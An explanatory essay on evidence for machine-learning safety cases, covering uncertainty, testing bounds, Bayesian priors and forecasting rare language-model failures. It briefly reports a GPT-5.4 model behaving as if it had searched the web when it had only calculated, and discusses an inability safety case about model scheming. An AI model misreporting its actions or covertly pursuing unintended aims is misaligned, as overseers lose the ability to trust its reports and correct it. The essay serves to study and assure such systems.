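# Evidence that reduces uncertainty in safety cases for machine learning

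## What is a safety case, and where does its uncertainty come from?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write safety cases to justify putting a system into service, and regulators and independent assessors examine them. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments about security or reliability. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) quotes the British defence standard of 2007, which requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case is therefore limited to a particular use and setting. For example, a case for a train brake on dry suburban track gives little support for using the same brake on an icy mountain line.

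The idea that developers should supply an explicit argument, and not only test reports, dates from the 1970s, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). In the 1990s, engineers began to lay out the argument as a tree.

Safety cases are harder to write for machine learning systems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional case depends on a precise specification, hazards that analysts can find systematically, and components that give the same output for the same input. Nobody writes a full specification for a large trained model. Its developers discover many of its abilities after training, and an outside supplier may change the model once the case is complete. People can still write a safety case for such a system, but much of it stays uncertain. The practical question is which evidence removes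 that uncertainty, how much it removes, and on what assumptions.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000." "The detector is reliable" becomes a claim only when someone defines "reliable." Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment, such as a test report or a field log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones, and evidence supports the smallest, so the safety case has the structure of a tree.

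Two notations for safety cases are common. In Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, rectangles represent claims, parallelograms represent reasoning steps and circles represent references to evidence. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, an explicit argument links each claim to its support and explains why that support is enough. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that using the notation does not establish that anything written in it is true.

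A camera-based pedestrian detector for a car will serve as the main example. It comes from Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, who work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. They set out a general argument for a trained model and then look for its weak points when the model is a deep neural network that recognises pedestrians. Cut down to its main branches, the tree looks like this:

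- **Top claim:** within its operational design domain (the stated roads, weather and speeds in which it may work), the detector locates pedestrians accurately enough and often enough.
  - The safety requirements are complete and consistent. *Evidence: standard definitions of road scenes, a list of known difficult situations, observations from real roads.*
  - The training and test data are good enough. *Evidence: a data selection policy, an analysis of coverage, checks on the labels.*
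  - The chosen design can meet the requirements. *Evidence: benchmarks on similar tasks, trials of the mechanisms that catch the model's errors.*
  - The trained model does meet them. *Evidence: test results and, for some narrow properties, formal proofs.*
  - The operator will notice and repair weaknesses that appear on the road. *Evidence: monitoring, and procedures for restricting or halting use.*

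The top claim comes with assumptions about the surroundings and the quality of the camera signal. A separate argument covers ordinary software bugs and hardware faults, because the detector can fail without either, for example when the sun is low or someone wears an unusual coat. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that Burton and Herd follow, calls such circumstances triggering conditions, meaning conditions in the world that expose a weakness of the system and can lead to harm.

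The top claim of a safety case is hard to state precisely. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) starts from the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" and lists what it leaves open, including which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. In a seminar talk, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) offered a more precise version, in which the detector must find each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate and a position error good enough to avoid collisions. Someone still has to choose and justify N, the detection rate and the position error.

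### Chance and lack of knowledge

Some uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world, which engineers call aleatoric uncertainty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps into the lane without warning. Collecting more data will not make that event less likely. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, the event may have a definite frequency that the engineers do not know, and more data can help them estimate it.

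Whether uncertainty counts as chance variation or lack of knowledge depends on the analysis. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out that adding features to the data tends to reduce chance variation but increase lack of knowledge, because the richer model is harder to fit. For example, a dark shape in a greyscale image might equally be a person or a post, and a model could only guess from that image alone. With a heat sensor added, a model could learn to tell them apart, given enough examples that include the sensor's readings.

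Epistemic uncertainty does not always go away with more data, although much of the machine-learning literature defines it that way. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates ignorance that more samples can remove from ignorance that only a change in the source of the data can remove. Its counterexample is an unknown quantity about which the training data carry no information, however many samples there are, but which a single observation from the right source would reveal. A team that records only daytime drives has the same problem with night-time pedestrians. This matters when budgeting for evidence, because the cheapest way to get more data is usually to collect more of the same.

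*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023), written at the car supplier Bosch, adds ontological uncertainty, which arises when the engineers' model of the world is incomplete. In that case, an event is missing from their list entirely, rather than listed with an unknown frequency.

### Three sources of doubt about the detector

Burton and Herd trace the uncertainty in a machine-learning component to the environment and task, the data, and the model. Each source creates doubt about the safety argument in a different way.

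Streets hold more kinds of people, clothing and behaviour than anyone can write down. This creates a semantic gap between what people intend the system to do and what they specify. Engineers must turn "do not hit people" into properties they can measure, such as the share of pedestrians detected or the stability of the output under sensor noise. They may leave out the property whose failure causes a collision, so a detector could meet every written requirement and still be dangerous. Streets also change, so an assumption in the specification that held at release may be false two years later.

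Data are another source of uncertainty. Training images and test images are both samples, and the people who label them make mistakes, sometimes more often for one kind of pedestrian than for another. If both sets lack the same cases, the test will not reveal the gap. Burton's talk calls a related difficulty the specification paradox: developers use machine learning because they cannot specify the behaviour they want, but they must then specify the conditions under which the learned behaviour is safe. Computer-generated images reduce labelling errors but add uncertainty about whether they resemble real streets closely enough.

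The model adds uncertainty because its behaviour between tested points is hard to predict. A deep network may handle one image correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same to a person, so passing a test on one image gives only limited support for a claim about similar images. The network's confidence scores may also mislead. Burton's 2022 paper sets the standard that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct, but a network trained in the usual way may not meet it.

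Whether a convincing safety case is possible depends on how uncertainty in the environment, the task and the system combines. Burton and Herd conclude that developers may eventually succeed where the environment and task are uncertain but the system is well understood, or where the system is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. Where all three are highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument for an acceptably low risk "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". This judgement comes from conceptual analysis, not experiment. Their supporting example is an easy case. Burton and other colleagues had earlier built what Burton and Herd call a convincing case for a chassis-control function that used a simple learning method in a well-understood environment. A pedestrian detector on open city streets is close to the hardest case, where all three are highly uncertain.

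### What "acceptably safe" means, and why a test only approximates it

The ideal requirement is a contract. For every input *i*, if the assumptions *A* hold, then the output of the model *M* must meet the guarantee *G*:

$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

No realistic detector satisfies this for every image. Burton and Herd therefore replace "every" with "often enough", and weight each input by the probability *P(i)* that it occurs in the operational design domain:

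$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

The denominator is the total probability of all inputs that satisfy the assumptions. The numerator is the total probability of those inputs on which the detector also meets its guarantee. The ratio is the probability of success in real use, and it must be at least the acceptance criterion *AC*. If the detector may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, *AC* is 0.9999.

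A developer cannot compute this ratio because nobody knows *P(i)* for city traffic. The developer can instead compute a measured failure rate, which is the number of tested inputs on which the detector failed divided by the number tested. Every tested input counts once, however common or rare it is on the road.

A hypothetical example shows how far the measured miss rate can be from the actual one. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 by night. If 5% of the test cases are from the night, the measured rate is about 0.6 misses in 10,000, which is within the limit of 1. If 30% of real encounters happen at night, the actual rate is about 3.1 in 10,000, three times the limit. This gap arises even though nobody made an error in the test, and a larger test with the same mixture of cases would only measure the 0.6 more precisely. The measured rate can also overstate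 the danger, when testers fill the test set with hard cases.

The mixture is one cause of the gap. Another is that testers often cannot check the guarantee directly, so they measure something related instead. For instance, they measure the share of pedestrians detected in single images, while the guarantee concerns collisions. Burton and Herd therefore expect any honest safety case to combine numbers with qualitative reasons. The numbers give the measured rate, and the qualitative reasons must justify applying it to real roads. A later section covers the choice of test cases.

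### Where doubt enters the argument

Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence an assurance deficit. They locate these gaps where a safety case relies on an unproven assertion, and they distinguish three kinds of assertion.

*Asserted context* is the assumption that the background facts, such as the list of hazards and the definition of the operating conditions, are right. For the detector, Burton asks whether people agree on what constitutes a pedestrian and on where and how pedestrians may appear. *Asserted evidence* (Hawkins and colleagues write "asserted solution") is the assumption that a piece of evidence is trustworthy and appropriate to its claim. Test evidence can be flawed because testers may run the wrong version of the software, depart from the procedure, or judge the results by a faulty standard. Hawkins and colleagues observe that it is generally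 easier to argue that evidence is trustworthy than that it is appropriate. For the detector, checking that a test report is genuine takes an afternoon, but showing that the test images represent a city is a research problem. *Asserted inference* is the assumption that the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the larger one. For example, a list of five measured properties supports the claim that the detector is safe only if no other property matters.

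An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge about the system, and the evidence that would fill it might turn out favourable or unfavourable. A developer who finds one can change the design, restrict the use, add an independent line of argument or gather more evidence. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no team can close every deficit, and suggest that the effort spent on each should reflect the risk it carries. A claim's residual uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains after all the evidence has been weighed. A deficit differs in scope from a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. Defeaters are discussed later, along with methods for finding them.

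Deficits also differ in depth, which Burton and Herd grade using four levels from *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* by the economist Dow (2012). The examples on the right apply the levels to the detector.

| Level | What is uncertain | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | Whether the next pedestrian appears in glare or in shade |
| 2 | How precisely the data fix a probability | The width of the confidence interval around the measured miss rate |
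| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the tested properties cover the errors that cause collisions |
| 4 | Whether anyone knows the structure behind the outcomes | Whether the definition of "pedestrian" leaves out people or situations that matter |

*Types of uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) gives a second scale, which grades how hard the judgement is at any level. Under *certainty* the judge has full knowledge, which no one has of city traffic. *Mild* uncertainty still allows a precise probability, such as a miss rate estimated from a large random sample of the roads in question. *Severe* uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise judgement, and *ignorance* allows none. Burton and Herd rate uncertainty about what counts as a pedestrian as severe at level 4, possibly ignorance. They mention, as one remedy, requiring the system to detect all obstacles,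 human or not, which avoids having to define a pedestrian. They place uncertainty about whether the derived requirements are complete at level 3. They place uncertainty about mechanisms that flag out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training and test data, at levels 3 and 4, because such inputs are rare and hard to define.

For high confidence, Burton and Herd want no more than mild uncertainty at each of the four levels. A case can therefore be weak despite a very narrow confidence interval, because the interval measures uncertainty at level 2. More test images of the same kind will narrow it but won't reduce the uncertainty at levels 3 and 4.

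### Weighing a piece of evidence

Confidence in a claim should rise when the evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio expresses this. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*,

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

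Suppose a reviewer gives even odds, 1 to 1, to the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. The detector then passes a track test. The reviewer thinks a detector would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability of the claim rises from 50% to 75%. If the test were so easy that a detector would pass with probability 0.8 even if the claim were false, the ratio would be 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and the probability would rise only to 53%, although the report would show the same pass.

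Most of the difficulty lies in the denominator, because the claim can be false in different ways. The detector may be slightly too weak, or it may be unable to detect people in wheelchairs, and a test may expose one of these faults but miss the other.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace the logarithm of this ratio to Turing and Good's wartime codebreaking. They also show how evidence can look strong but carry no weight. Suppose a team must show that its test oracle, which decides whether a test output is correct, is sound. (For the detector, the human labels are the oracle.) The team reports that the oracle worked well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little. The oracle would have produced the same good record whether or not it is sound for the new requirements, so the ratio is 1 and the record carries no weight. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually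 recommend putting numbers on these probabilities. They expect most of the benefit to come from asking how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, with answers such as "low" or "high". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise advises experts to look at several measures of weight, including how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false.

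### A second example: a language model that lacks a dangerous ability

The likelihood ratio matters even more for large language models, where developers often rest the case on an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause a given harm. Lee and colleagues give the typical claim as "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". Google DeepMind made such a case for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend, by arguing that its model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of that case by reviewers from Arcadia Impact, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. The evidence came from proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity.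 According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a formal weighing found that these tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims that the model lacked the two abilities at the levels that would matter in deployment. A model that had the abilities might have produced much the same results. The same source finds "stealth" and "basic situational awareness" inadequately defined, as "pedestrian" was in the earlier example. The detector's developers can count failures to learn how often it fails, but the language model's developers need to know that it could not succeed, and a failed attempt may mean only that the testers prompted it badly or that it did not try.

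## How much can testing alone show?

The most direct evidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is a long run of tests without a miss. A developer can use elementary probability to calculate how long the run must be, and to work out which claims testing can settle before release and which need other support.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the detector misses each test pedestrian with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other tests. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses *n* so that a detector exactly at the limit would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

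$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 tests.

If the plan allows one miss, the tester must add the probability of exactly one failure:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{4.74}{p}$$

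A plan that allows one miss needs about 47,400 tests, and the tester has to choose the plan in advance. If the tester plans for 29,956 tests with no misses, then extends the run to 47,400 after a single miss, the detector gets two chances to pass. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit then passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%.

The 95% figure means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that this detector has a 95% probability of being good. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is therefore at most 0.05, while the numerator depends on how good the detector really is. A detector that misses 1 in 100,000 would pass with probability 0.74, which gives a ratio of about 15. One that misses 1 in 20,000 also satisfies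 the claim, but would pass with probability of only 0.22. A developer needs a detector roughly ten times better than the claim to have a good chance of proving it this way.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but neighbouring video frames show the same person in nearly the same pose. If 30,000 images come from 3,000 encounters, and the images of each encounter pass or fail together, the tester has in effect run 3,000 tests, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this dependence with a separate probability that one failure is followed by another, and lets the assessor state how confident they are that the dependence exists.

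The tests must also follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Otherwise the bound applies only to the mix of inputs tested, as in the earlier example of day and night. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to calculate it for one environment from measurements in another.

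The system must stay the same throughout testing. If the developer retrains the detector after test 20,000, the strict count goes back to zero, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary programs, where a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount and only another long run without failure can rule that out.

Finally, someone must recognise a failure when it happens. If the labels hide half of the detector's misses, 29,956 apparently clean tests support a limit of only 1 in 5,000. Checking whether an answer is correct also often makes a test much slower than normal operation, as Butler and Finelli (1993) observe in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

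Correlated tests and overlooked failures weaken the bound by a factor that engineers can estimate, but the wrong mixture of test cases or a change to the model can invalidate it, and engineers cannot detect this from the test record.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would still give a poor estimate of the rate.

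They also checked two possible shortcuts. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in real test data. To reach a given mean time to failure, a command-and-control system had to run for 22 times that long at an early stage of debugging and 70 times that long at a later one.

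Faster testing, the other shortcut, works for a system that receives few inputs. If a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 1.3 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs per second, so it has little idle time for testing to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian reasoning. An observer with no prior beliefs who has watched a system run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will last another *t*. Even odds on a further billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without failure. Regulators ask for a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in critical aircraft systems, which nobody can demonstrate by testing. The requirement is still reasonable, because even at that rate the probability that the failure ever occurs in a fleet of 1,000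 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

For cars, the best-known calculation is by Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report of the RAND Corporation. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which an autonomous car would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. One fatality raises the distance to about 435 million miles. To show that the car is 20% better than human drivers, when fatalities do occur at that improved rate, takes about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would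 need tens and sometimes hundreds of years for such distances, so test-driving alone could not settle the question before release. (Crash records from cars already in service are a separate kind of evidence, discussed later.)

Testing may still support more modest claims. Collecting thirty thousand separate encounters with pedestrians is expensive, but a large developer can do it.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

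Engineers usually know something about a system's safety before they test it. They may have verified a simple emergency-stop mechanism, run simulations or built similar systems. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in a prior distribution, which spreads probability over all possible failure rates before testing begins. But hardly anyone holds beliefs that detailed. An assessor who chooses a distribution for convenience adds assumptions that nobody has defended, and those assumptions can determine the result when tests produce few or no failures.

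Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. Zhao and colleagues apply it to the same question as Kalra and Paddock, in three steps.

1. The assessor states only the part of the belief that they can defend. In the example, they are 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal *ε* of 1.09 fatal accidents per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers. They also accept that no car can do better than 1 in 10¹⁵, because tyres and engines fail.
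2. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. A theorem identifies the one that leads to the lowest final confidence in the claim. For driving without fatalities, this prior has only two points. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to establish, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest one to expose by driving it.
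3. Bayes' rule updates this worst prior with *n* miles free of fatalities. If *θ* is the prior confidence, the final confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Over 69 million miles, a car with the goal fatality rate would have a 0.99 probability of causing no fatalities, and a car with the human rate would have a 0.47 probability. The final confidence is 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%. The result depends heavily on *θ*. In the table below, the figures for 10% and 90% are from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two are calculated with the same formula.

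| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost the same test distance as Kalra and Paddock calculated. For the pedestrian detector, someone already 80% confident that it misses no more than 1 in 100,000 would need about 17,300 tests without a miss instead of 29,956.

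But the prior must itself be justified. In the last row of the table, no driving is necessary because the assessor is already 95% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which is more than the claim under test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter road test. Littlewood and Strigini show that past successes build up a prior slowly. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses, and the observer started out ignorant, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight, and each of those products would need a record long enough to show that it had met the same extreme goal.

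Zhao and colleagues expect strong priors to come from safety mechanisms that work without machine learning and are simple enough to verify by conventional means. This is a fair argument for a mechanism that stops the car. It gives less support to a claim about the detector, because the mechanism only helps if something triggers it.

The method does protect against some misuse. With the prior in the example, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. Fatalities also sharply increase the mileage required. For a target 20% better than human drivers and 43 recorded fatalities, the method requires 79 billion miles, about 16 times the classical figure. However, a prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. The worst prior for a question such as whether the rate is below a limit is not the worst for one such as what the expected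 rate is, so an assessor who reuses it can end up too optimistic.

An extension of the method estimates how much more driving is needed after the system changes. Suppose a car has driven its 69 million miles and the developer then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no more driving is needed. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor had a strong prior belief that the old version was safe, but is only moderately confident that the new one is no worse. The same numbers apply if the unchanged car moves to another city.

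### Why a single recall figure overstates performance

Developers usually report a tested model's performance as one number, such as its recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, argue that such a number hides how much evidence lies behind it and how far other properties of the model and data support it. They use subjective logic, a formalism in which an opinion about a claim has three parts: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the share that the evidence does not commit either way. The three sum to one. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

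$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 acts like two imaginary observations, and its influence shrinks as real observations accumulate. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution over the true success rate, which can be used to calculate an interval for that rate.

Herd and Burton trained an 18-layer neural network on a German collection of traffic-sign images in 43 classes. They imagined it in a car that drives itself on motorways and must return control to the driver at roadworks, so a missed construction sign could be dangerous. Only 480 of the 12,629 test images showed construction signs. The network found 470 of them and missed 10, a recall of 98%. The opinion is therefore 470/482 = 0.975 belief, 10/482 = 0.021 disbelief and 2/482 = 0.004 uncertainty. Herd and Burton take the lower end of the corresponding interval, 95.6%,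 as the safer figure.

They then used trust discounting to adjust the opinion for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence scores match its success rate. This method multiplies belief and disbelief in the recall by the belief that the scores are well calibrated, and moves the remainder into uncertainty. It lowered the cautious estimate to 94%. A third step, which adjusted for how completely the data cover the operating conditions, was a hypothetical calculation not based on measurement. With 99% coverage the lower end falls to 91%, and with 90% coverage it falls to 70%.

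Some of the paper's arithmetic is wrong. The first interval is labelled 95% confidence but matches 99%. At 95%, its lower end would be about 96.2%. The paper's formula gives 0.004 for the uncertainty about calibration, but the printed value is 0.0002. The two errors roughly cancel, so the corrected figure after the calibration step is still about 94%.

The effect of sample size is well supported because it follows from the counts. Even 480 hits out of 480 would have shown only that the network misses fewer than about 1 sign in 160, however large the rest of the test set. The calibration discount is more debatable. Herd and Burton reason that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, but the 470 hits and 10 misses already include any errors it caused in the test. They acknowledge that they examined only a few metrics, used only an operation that increases uncertainty, and have not yet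 checked whether the resulting intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty. The experiment also covers only one network and one data set. It is good evidence for reporting an interval, but weaker evidence for any particular size of discount.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models make the problem of scale worse. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, after which users send it billions. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly find none, but a million user queries will have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

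In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the highest elicitation probabilities give an early sign of what a larger set of queries would contain.

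Their forecast converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score declines in a straight line as the score increases. The method fits this line and extends it to predict scores in larger sets of queries. With 1,000 test queries, for example, it fits the line from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, then extends it to the top 0.001% to predict the score of the worst query among 100,000.

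Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes and models, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the most extreme. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind in a safety case because they understate the risk. Even a tenfold margin would have been too small in up to 14% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

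Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is easy to compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller check with sampled answers, forecasts of whether any query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, which fails when attackers adapt to the model. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and a forecast based on ten points varies with which queries happen to be in the test set.

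Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, remove the reliance on fixed sentences. They first show how little a single answer reveals. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. To avoid so much sampling, they alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how probable it was under the original model *p* relative to the unsafe version *q*:

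$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *h* is 1 if a judge rates answer *xᵢ* as harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

The same study found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one phrasing is weak evidence about another. But estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests reliably predicted the worst case in the other 70%. This was a much shorter extrapolation than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen part was little more than twice the size of the measured part. The method requires access to the model's weights and a dependable judge, and the experiments covered small models answering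 single requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats direct estimation and forecasting as complementary, because forecasts can use accurate values for single queries.

Other work in 2026 reduces the number of test runs by searching for the inputs on which a model fails. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes some 10 million random samples. (The zero-failure bound needs 300,000, but it gives only an upper limit on the rate.) On school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, they found that failures cluster. For one problem, 82% of a model's errors occurred when it used the fraction 2/7. Sampling such inputs more often, then correcting for the oversampling, cut the number of runs by a factor of up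 to 156. The method depends on the search finding the cluster. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to support an estimate, although those are where a safety case would most need one.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of severe behaviour without access to the model's internals. They move towards the behaviour in stages and multiply the probabilities of the stages, so three stages of 1 in 10 give 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model produces excessively long output. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour also remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a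 model to produce such examples, and no earlier method beat the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by repeated sampling and training on them.

The closest comparison of test results with real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. The same automated grader counted misbehaviour in these replies and, later, in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Among kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

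The rates themselves were harder to predict. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most. Its largest error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

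Even an accurate simulation can miss rare failures if it is too small. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. They add that this would still miss failures that arise from a new model's new abilities, if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use them.

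## How can a developer show that the tests match real use?

The wrong operational profile distorts a test result. Suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of day scenes and 2% of night scenes, and that night scenes make up 10% of the test but 40% of real use. The failure rate would be 0.29% in the test and 0.86% in real use.

A developer who knows the 40% figure can correct the result without running another test, by calculating the day and night failure rates separately and weighting them by their real frequencies. But this works only for conditions that someone thought to record. Suppose the night failures all happen on wet roads, which make up a quarter of the night test scenes, so the failure rate on wet nights is 8%. In a city where half the nights are wet, the night rate doubles to 4% and the overall rate rises to 1.66%, even though the developer has corrected for darkness.

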